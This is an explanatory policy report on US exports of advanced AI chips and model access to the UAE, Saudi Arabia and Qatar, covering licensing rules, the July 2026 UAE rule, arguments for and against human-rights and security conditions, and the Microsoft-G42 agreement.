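# Human-rights conditions on exporting frontier AI and computing power to authoritarian states

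## The Gulf AI deals and the US export rules that govern them

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available, need enormous computing power, or compute, to train and run. Most of that compute comes from specialized chips designed by American companies, chiefly Nvidia, and the US government controls where those companies may sell them. Since 2025 it has approved large sales to the Persian Gulf monarchies, which have money, land and cheap energy for data centers but are not democracies. The approvals carry security conditions meant to keep the chips from rival states, chiefly China. People disagree over whether they should also carry human-rights conditions, which would forbid uses such as political surveillance or make the sale depend on avoiding them. Some think certain sales should not happen at all.

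In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the best it sold at the time for training large models.

Both buyers are in effect arms of their governments. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51% of Humain, and the state oil company Aramco owns the other 49%, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026).

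The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a later Humain plan for about 27,000 Nvidia chips and 84 megawatts of power. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need roughly 110 megawatts, enough for a couple of very large data centers but only a small part of what either country wants to build.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promises to monitor compliance. It justifies the sales on the grounds of American dominance in AI. It contains no human-rights condition and does not mention police, surveillance or the treatment of citizens.

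### Chips, data centers and models

The Gulf deals export three different things, and the seller keeps a different amount of control over each.

The simplest deals are sales of the chips themselves. In May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with a first batch of 18,000 GB300 chips for a network of data centers. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) expected Humain to own and operate everything in those data centers. Nvidia cannot see what a customer's chips are doing, and a processor that trains a weather model can analyze camera footage just as readily. The owner doesn't need an American company's model either, since developers in several countries publish models that anyone can download. The remaining controls are the terms of the export license and the power to refuse the next order. Humain's Nvidia-based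 cloud service is already running workloads for the Saudi government, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

An American company keeps more control when it runs the Gulf data center itself, as Microsoft does under its arrangement with G42. In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside buildings that G42 owns, which lets it decide who gets an account and close existing ones. The two companies also signed a binding agreement, whose text they have not released. It requires G42 to screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities, and Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London. But the Emirati side still controls the buildings, and Chavez points out that the agreement appears to cover only the part Microsoft operates, so G42's other AI projects fall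 outside it.

The third export is access to models. A customer sends requests to a model that the developer hosts, and the developer can log them, set terms of use and cut the customer off. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such a partnership between OpenAI, G42 and Abu Dhabi's state oil company ADNOC. The partners announced it on November 2, 2026, and plan to use OpenAI's models in oil production and business decisions. Abu Dhabi investment firms signed further agreements with OpenAI at the same time, covering AI in public administration among other subjects.

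The developer's control depends on keeping the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. A January 2025 rule would have required US government permission to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The US government removed that control from the regulations in November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so the decision to place weights in a Gulf data center now rests mostly with the company that owns them.

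A single Gulf campus may combine these categories, with chips that G42 owns and uses, chips that Microsoft or Oracle rents out, and OpenAI's models running on either.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination country, the user and the use. BIS lists controlled items by number, and AI chips above a set performance level have their own entries. It also sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. Group A:5 contains close US partners. The D groups mark various concerns, including missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5, which includes China).

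When a sale needs a license, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults other departments, including State and Defense, and decides under a published review policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS issues the license unless officials find a reason against it, and a presumption of denial means the reverse. Case-by-case review falls between the two. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also contains examples of the conditions a license can carry. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips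 remotely.

A license covers a particular sale, and BIS can revoke it. The rules still apply after delivery, so a buyer may need permission to resell the chips abroad or pass them to someone else in the same country. Passing them to a user or place that the license does not allow is called diversion. BIS looks for diversion through end-use checks, which are inspections or inquiries into who is using an exported item and for what.

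Since November 19, 2026, a data center anywhere in the world has needed authorization to use controlled American chips to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this also applies to chips already installed. The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, equivalent to only a few hundred Blackwell chips. The requirement depends on the customer's nationality. G42 would need a license to rent that much compute to a firm in Shanghai, but this control would not require one if the same compute ran a surveillance program for an Emirati ministry.

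Finally, BIS can allow a class of sales without a license. Here, "license-free access" means that a named buyer can receive controlled chips without an application for each sale. The exporter keeps records, but no official reviews the sale before the chips ship.

### From the 2023 controls to the Stargate campus

The United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later BIS extended the license requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which included the Gulf states because they were in D:4. US officials feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China, and the rule effectively barred major sales to the region, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The government still allowed some exports, including advanced chips approved in September 2024 for a Microsoft-operated facility in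 the UAE, with limits on access and use.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have governed chip exports worldwide. Close allies could buy freely. For most other countries, including the Gulf monarchies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval until a country's total reached its cap, and would then refuse. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorization to build abroad if they kept at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country that was not a close ally. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (BIS, 2025) lists "human rights abuses, including mass surveillance" among the risks, but the conditions BIS attached to exports concerned security and diversion.

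The rule never took practical effect. Chip companies and several US partners objected to it, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty afterward over which parts of the old regime still applied. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

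That same May, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Under a preliminary understanding, the UAE could import as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Chavez, who collected the reported terms, expected licenses to exclude Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights. The UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in American data centers.

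The centerpiece was a campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The campus has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which press accounts often confuse with the 1-gigawatt capacity of Stargate UAE, a cluster within it that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first stage of Stargate UAE is 200 megawatts. G42 funds and owns the site, while the American companies are to run the computing systems and the models. At full capacity, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

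The chips were not released immediately. Chavez wrote in October 2025 that Stargate UAE still had no export authorization. The November approvals were therefore the first large release directly to G42 or Humain, and G42's 35,000 chips were about a third of the yearly share that the May understanding had set aside for it.

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the data centers targets. In March, strikes hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had also struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because it had helped US military intelligence. Reuters's *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people familiar with the Abu Dhabi project who said that the Emiratis were rethinking the 5-gigawatt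 plan. The single campus now looks likely to become a set of dispersed sites. Work on Stargate UAE continued, and in October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished.

The war also brought the UAE and the United States closer. BIS cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as a reason for its next rule change.

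### The rule of July 10, 2026

On that day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which includes close American partners. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the change as a boost to an ally that is increasingly important to US strategy toward Iran. Much of the change concerns goods other than chips. Approved buyers can now receive certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) license exception. The new status also ends restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programs, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

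The UAE's membership in Country Group A:5 would normally have lifted the license requirement on AI chips for the whole country. BIS kept the requirement but exempted the buyers listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | License-free | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
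| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | License-free | No | Lapses on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | License-free | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | License required | No | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Everyone else | License required | No | May ask BIS for a place on the list |

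The first row is the broadest grant. Any Emirati government agency can receive the best American AI chips without an application to BIS, and the text makes no exception for the police or the security services. Without an application, officials also have no set point at which to weigh human rights. The EAR's separate restrictions on certain end uses and named users still apply to everyone on the list.

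The same row excludes state-owned companies, so ADNOC cannot import chips without a license. But the list does not prohibit ADNOC from renting compute from G42, which can import them without one.

The rule gives G42 and Core42 provisional status. After April 2027 they must apply to keep it unless they have become US companies by then, and BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. Other firms can ask BIS to add them to the list, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The only criteria BIS published are US national security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record of compliance. BIS expects the whole rule to save exporters only about 50 license applications a year, though one application can cover thousands of chips.

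BIS defends the change partly by pointing to its local supervision. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling networks, which it says is meant to stop diversion, and it describes the country as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. Critics have pointed to other possible motives, including an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle's purchase of 49% of the Trump family's crypto venture.

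### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Saudi Arabia started level with the UAE in November 2025 and has since fallen behind. It gained nothing from the July rule, and Humain still buys under licenses. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that such a license "may be ephemeral", since officials can revoke it for a specific product or user. She suggested two possible explanations for the gap. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status only India shares, and the presence of the BIS officer may make its compliance easier for American officials to judge. Members of Congress have raised concerns about both countries' links to China, so those links do not clearly distinguish the two.

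Despite its weaker position, Humain aims for 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030. Its October 2026 plan for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, some of them for an unnamed American customer, depends on US approval. Each such request gives US officials a chance to add or tighten conditions, a chance they no longer have with the Emirati armed forces.

### The governments that are buying

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and the ruler of Abu Dhabi is its president. It has no political parties, and its national council, half of which is elected, has only an advisory role. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of activists, lawyers and academics, many of whom were already in jail. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with no national elections. Its courts have given people long prison terms for social media posts, and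 Amnesty International counted at least 345 executions there in 2024. In a report released in 2021, US intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed, now the chairman of Humain, had approved the operation in which Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The crown prince denies ordering it.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, more than four times what G42 and Humain together received a year earlier. Qatar is a hereditary emirate that has held legislative elections only once, and its voters approved ending them in 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives the terms ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's official name for AI). Up to 100,000 of the chips are for QAI, the state AI company,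 and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies will operate in the country. The announced conditions cover physical access, remote access and customer screening, and again none concerns human rights.

China is the largest licensed buyer on record, and it is the country the Gulf security conditions are meant to guard against. The Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, which draws on documents released by a House committee. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD model, both older than the GB300. How many reached China is unclear, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 there.

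## The case for selling American AI to the Gulf with few conditions

The November 2025 approvals carried security conditions but no human-rights conditions, and supporters of the sales think that was about right. The Trump administration holds this view most firmly. Nvidia and Microsoft pressed Washington to loosen chip restrictions on friendly countries, according to *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026). Analysts such as Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, have argued for the sales at length. These supporters accept terms meant to keep chips out of Chinese hands, but they object to slow approvals and to political demands on the buyers.

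### Why spread American technology

Supporters expect other governments to build AI data centers whatever Washington does, so they think American policy can affect only whose equipment goes into them. The White House made a version of this argument in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which aims to export the whole American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and technical standards) to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance." The White House called failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would turn those countries toward America's rivals. Under the plan, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete export packages, and government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank help arrange the deals. The deals must meet American security requirements, but the plan attaches no human-rights condition to them.

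Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, proposes that the United States trade AI chips for Gulf energy and capital. Training frontier models takes advanced chips, capital, electricity, skilled engineers and fast network connections, and a country that lacks any one of them cannot compete at the top. The United States has the best chips but is struggling to generate enough power. China installed more than 210 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2025, while the entire American solar fleet should reach only about 182 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The six Gulf monarchies hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas reserves and a third of its crude oil, and their sovereign wealth funds can commit money without a parliament's approval. Soliman estimates that the region could take 5 to 10% of the AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade. He is a director at McLarty Associates,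 which advises clients on technology and energy, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm, supported his report.

The most direct return to the United States is revenue. In the Oval Office in November 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed said Saudi Arabia would spend about $50 billion on chips in the short term and hundreds of billions later, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia* (2025). Soliman expects Gulf data centers to sell compute across the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia, where more than 1.5 billion people live and many countries cannot build enough computing capacity of their own.

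The influence gained from these sales is harder to measure in dollars. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, compares the data centers with military bases. As the United States closes or consolidates bases in the Middle East, American-backed data centers and cloud controls can quietly do some of the same work of keeping partners aligned, and whoever builds first sets the technical standards. Selling American equipment also gives US officials information about the data centers that use it. G42 and Humain must report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and an American company that runs a Gulf data center knows who its customers are. A buyer of Chinese chips would not have to give Washington this information.

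Soliman calls this approach "compute diplomacy". In his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, he describes the competition with China as a "compute marathon" in which the side with the most compute available leads. On this view, a chip in Abu Dhabi that runs under American rules adds to the American total. He concedes that the November approvals were modest in size and values them mainly because they created a legal route that Washington could use for much larger sales and then reuse with the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia.

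Some critics would rather build in Canada, Norway, Finland and Australia. Soliman wants data centers there too, but he doubts that close allies alone can meet the demand. He also thinks those alliances can survive some chips going elsewhere, while American influence in the Gulf would shrink if the United States stayed out and its competitors did not. The chip shortage is a harder problem for his argument, because a chip sent to the Gulf may be one that Europe does not get. His remedy is more factories, possibly including one in the Gulf run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, but new factories take years to build and would not ease the shortage soon. BIS addressed the same worry in a single phrase of its July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, promising the Emiratis access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout" but not explaining how.

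### What strict conditions would cost

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI as the deals took shape, made the case against tighter terms most often. He warned in May 2025 that China would make these deals if the United States did not, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He has also argued that withholding chips would push the Gulf states toward China, as Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) reports. At a conference in July 2025 he blamed President Biden's export controls for holding back friendly countries. The United States already had hostile relations with Iran on one side of the Persian Gulf, he said, and he asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (Combs (2025) took the question as the headline of a report on the event.)

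The objections to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) calls a backlash from allies and partners, are some evidence for selling with few conditions. Soliman had warned in *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf* that strict controls, if not carefully explained, could look like an attempt to hold back Saudi and Emirati growth. The two governments might then try to depend less on American technology.

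Delay does harm of its own, because an AI chip is most valuable in the short time before the next generation arrives. *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told a conference that none of the chips promised to G42 had arrived six months after the November approvals. She attributed the delay to hesitation over security in Congress and the administration. Soliman, who also spoke at the conference, blamed the lack of clear policy.

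He proposes making the rules predictable. He wants the Commerce Department to publish the security terms behind the November approvals, set a timetable from approval to delivery, and designate the Gulf states as "trusted AI allies". He would also give Gulf investors a faster path through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. That path would still carry conditions on who uses the technology, who works on site, where the equipment is located and which other technology partners the investor has.

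Soliman thinks that for now only the United States can equip data centers on the scale the Gulf wants, and that China may catch up within a few years. He sees this as a window in which the United States can "lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem". But if he is right, a buyer who dislikes American terms today has no comparable supplier to turn to, so conditions should be less likely to drive buyers away now than later. A supporter of the sales could reply that a government planning a decade of construction will remember which supplier made it wait.

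### Why supporters trust the buyers

The United States sells sensitive technology to many countries based on their past conduct, and the administration argues that the UAE has earned the same treatment. In explaining the July rule, BIS cited decades of cooperation against Iran and Iran-backed armed groups. It also called the UAE the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and a source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

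Sacks has dismissed the fear that chips sold to the UAE would end up serving China as "bogus". In March 2026, during the war with Iran, he said he did not think Iran would be bombing Emirati data centers if they were serving China. The strikes show which side Iran thinks the UAE is on, but they are weaker evidence about who uses any particular data center, since Iran may not know or care.

Sacks also argued in July 2025 that people imagine AI chips "like diamonds in a briefcase", when they sit inside machines the size of mainframe computers that an inspector can easily count. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, made the same point about racks that weigh tonnes. The size of the machines makes them hard to steal from a known building, but it does not stop a company from ordering servers under false pretenses. The week before Sacks spoke in March 2026, the Justice Department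 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged scheme to send large quantities of American AI servers to China.

### What the Gulf governments want

Gulf officials first argue that their economies need AI. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, told the July 2025 conference that his country had seen its pearl industry collapse before oil and gas made it rich. Its leaders expected oil and gas to be disrupted eventually too, and began investing in AI early. Soliman (2026) adds in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that influence is also at stake, because the power that came with crude oil has begun to fade.

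Saudi Arabia's case is partly about labor. The crown prince said in the Oval Office that a shortage of workers could limit the kingdom's growth, and that the country would need "a lot of computing power to replace jobs in the long term". He insisted that the purchases met a real Saudi need and were not meant to please Trump.

These governments also want sovereignty: compute on their own soil, under their own laws, and some say in how the technology develops. Soliman suggests that they jointly train models in Arabic and English, with each state keeping its data at home and offering the models to its own agencies. Their wish to depend less on anyone is in tension with Washington's hope that they will build on American technology and find it hard to leave, but for now both aims lead the Gulf states to buy American technology.

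Gulf governments also present themselves as investors with something to offer in return. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, wrote in March 2026 that the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment framework with the United States would stay on track despite the war. The crown prince raised Saudi Arabia's pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, also said that the UAE and the United States were together setting a "Gold Standard" for protecting models, chips and data.

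To Gulf governments, terms that other partners escape look like an insult. Biden's rule would have let close allies buy chips freely while capping sales to the Gulf states. CFIUS gives special treatment to investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, while Gulf investors can face heightened scrutiny. Soliman thinks this leaves Gulf money in a "gray zone" just when American AI companies need it. The Gulf governments want the equal treatment Trump supported when a reporter asked whether Saudi Arabia would get the same F-35 fighter jets as Israel. He said both were great allies and should get "top of the line".

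### What this side says about human rights

The Trump administration holds that outsiders should not try to change how the Gulf is governed. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) calls past pressure on the Gulf monarchies a "misguided experiment with hectoring". Under the strategy, the United States should applaud reform that "emerges organically" and otherwise accept the region's leaders as they are. In remarks posted by HYGO News, Trump said that too many presidents had used American policy to punish foreign leaders for their sins, and that judging those leaders is God's job while his own is to defend America.

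Supporters also argue that restraint works better. Trump (2025), in *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, credited the region's own people with its transformation, including "expanding personal freedoms", and contrasted it with the failure of American nation-building in Kabul and Baghdad. In the Oval Office that November, he praised the crown prince's record on human rights and said the prince "knew nothing" about the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, which contradicts the American intelligence assessment. The crown prince called the killing a "huge mistake" and said that Saudi Arabia had investigated it and changed its system to prevent a repeat.

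Supporters also argue that engagement improves conduct. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House has said that the UAE deal brings the world's AI closer to American values. The Action Plan criticizes Chinese companies for trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, so a supporter can argue that a Gulf state using American systems is at least not adopting those standards. G42 is the clearest case of a buyer changing its behavior, having sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance before Microsoft invested. That change concerned China, not the treatment of Emirati citizens, and Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the assets later passed to another investment vehicle controlled by the same national security adviser who chairs G42.

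Finally, supporters can argue that the United States applies human-rights tests selectively. Deccan Herald's *Trump's pledge to the Middle East* describes how Trump, in promising his Riyadh audience no more "lectures on how to live", played to old grievances in a region that remembers the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan. Abdel Aziz Aluwaisheg, a columnist for the Saudi newspaper Arab News, noted that the new strategy left American policy toward Israel unchanged, though his complaint was about burden-sharing. Chip sales are a clearer example, because Washington has approved them to Chinese companies too, and a human-rights test that applied to Abu Dhabi but not to Beijing would be hard to defend on principle. But this inconsistency is as much a reason to apply a test to everyone as to apply it to no one.

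### The factual claims behind the case

Anyone who accepts this case has to accept most of the following:

- If the United States withheld chips, or sold them on terms the Gulf states disliked, those states could get comparable compute elsewhere, chiefly from China, soon enough to matter.
- Selling chips gives the United States influence over the buyer that lasts after delivery.
- American officials and companies can see enough of what happens in Gulf data centers to catch diversion and serious misuse.
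- The buyers will keep their security promises, and the investment they have pledged will arrive.
- Data centers in the Gulf add to the compute that the United States and its closest allies can use, and do not simply take scarce chips from them.
- American AI adds little to the repression these governments can already carry out, or American involvement restrains them by more than the technology helps them.
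- The compute and the stakes in AI companies that the Gulf monarchies acquire will not give them power that the United States later regrets.

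## The case for selling only under security conditions

Former Biden administration officials and many Washington analysts agree with supporters of the sales that Gulf money and energy could strengthen American AI, and that drawing the Gulf states away from Chinese technology is worth some risk. But they think the sales serve American interests only if Washington controls where the chips go, who rents them, and how well operators guard the model weights in the data centers.

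Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told reporters in April 2024 that on emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp", according to *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald. Chavez wants Washington to move from one-off transactions to lasting frameworks. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the most detailed list of terms.

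### The proposed conditions

The analysts begin with the number of chips, because a buyer with enough of them could train models that rival the best American ones. They count in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip one generation older than Blackwell. They consider tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 within two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build data centers as large as the leading American ones. If one company had a million by 2027, that could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

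By their estimate, one Blackwell GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 in November 2025 equal nearly 90,000 H100s, well under the 400,000 line. The 100,000 chips a year that the May 2025 understanding set aside for G42 would cross it during the second year. Any fixed cap also goes out of date as American companies build larger clusters.

Security conditions can also cover who owns the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would split them among several companies. If a few companies get large shipments, the two suggest using American subsidiaries or joint ventures with American firms. US officials can hold an American company responsible if chips go missing. In October 2025, the Commerce Department similarly approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle and left G42 waiting, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security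 in US chip talks*.

American ownership also guards against the host government changing its mind. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility that the Gulf states might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. An American operator makes a quiet takeover harder, but it could do little against an open one because the buildings are in the UAE.

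Sellers also need to screen remote customers, because a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips may be able to rent them over the internet from a data center abroad. When the Biden administration let Microsoft send chips to its UAE facility in 2024, it planned to bar China, Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions from access, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose a narrower limit. They would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work on the chips, but would leave ordinary cloud services open to keep Chinese firms dependent on foreign clouds.

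US officials also fear that telecom equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, could give Chinese intelligence a way into the networks around the chips. The Carnegie analysts would require buyers to remove technology from China and other adversaries and to cut financial ties with them. Lawfare would include cloud services, noting that the UAE's TAMM platform for government services runs on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. American investors face limits on funding Chinese AI, and Lawfare would restrict Gulf investment in it too. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

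Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want large data centers to protect model weights from theft by following the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI and matching the security Washington expects of contractors handling unclassified government data. G42 says it already runs its American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment" built under the guidance of both governments. It includes staff screening, access limits and continuous logging, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*.

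Buyers would also report regularly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on where the chips are and how the chips are protected, and would ask its permission before passing them on. If the reports revealed diversion, BIS could block further sales, which buyers need because the hardware lasts only three to five years. BIS would need enough staff to read the reports and follow up on them. The American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* notes that the agency went through layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget. It urges Congress to raise BIS funding from $171 million to about the $303 million the Commerce Department requested.

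Matching investment in the United States has more to do with keeping the industry at home than with guarding technology. Companies that can build quickly in Abu Dhabi have less reason to press for faster permits and more power in America. One remedy, proposed in the 2025 Just Security article, is to release the Gulf's chips in stages, each dependent on equal progress in building in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in July 2026 that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that such pledges often include projects already underway.

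### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

The April 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 put several of these conditions into a contract. Although it is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, its parties are the two companies. They negotiated it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and each company gave security assurances to its own government. The two governments signed no separate accord. The text is secret, so its terms are known only from company statements and press interviews.

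The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in four areas, according to Microsoft (2025). These are cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and "responsible AI", and checks on customers. Most of the specific duties fall on G42:

- It must stop using Huawei telecom equipment.
- It must keep Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's technology.
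- It must ask permission before sharing technology with other governments or militaries.
- It must let Microsoft audit how it uses the technology.
- It must comply with US regulations as they change.

In return, Microsoft invested in G42 and let it sell Microsoft services that run on advanced chips. Microsoft (2024) also announced that G42 would move its data platform to Azure, which gave Microsoft business as well as oversight.

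Microsoft can seek penalties against G42 through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. The company told Reuters that it could seize G42's assets in many countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said a second phase of the deal could include model weights. Operators could not encrypt weights while a model was running, and Smith thought a promising fix was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted access.

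The agreement helped Microsoft win export licenses from two administrations. Under Biden, Microsoft brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Some members of Congress were uneasy about the agreement. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that Congress had not received a full briefing. Microsoft later said it had consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and adopted some of their suggestions.

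The larger problem may be that the agreement appears to cover only the part of G42's business that Microsoft operates. G42 wants 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than the agreement provides for, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. If it gets that capacity, most of its compute could fall outside the agreement.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that one term of the accord did prohibit G42 from using the technology for surveillance. There was reason to include it. US intelligence agencies had described ToTok, a social media app launched in 2019, as an Emirati spying tool, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had led a firm involved in starting and running the app.

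Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 accounts of the agreement mention data protection and responsible AI, but not surveillance or human rights. Because the text is secret, it is unclear what counts as surveillance, and whether the ban covers a police force that buys services from G42 or only G42 itself. Enforcement also falls to Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership.

### Criticism of the July 2026 rule

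Washington had attached its security conditions to export licenses, so chips sold under the license-free access that BIS granted in July 2026 no longer carry them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) applies the Carnegie arguments to this change. G42 could now buy millions of chips without the terms the Commerce Department had set for earlier shipments. Limits on Chinese customers renting the chips remotely also lapsed, and Washington would have less visibility and less legal authority to protect model weights. The article found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

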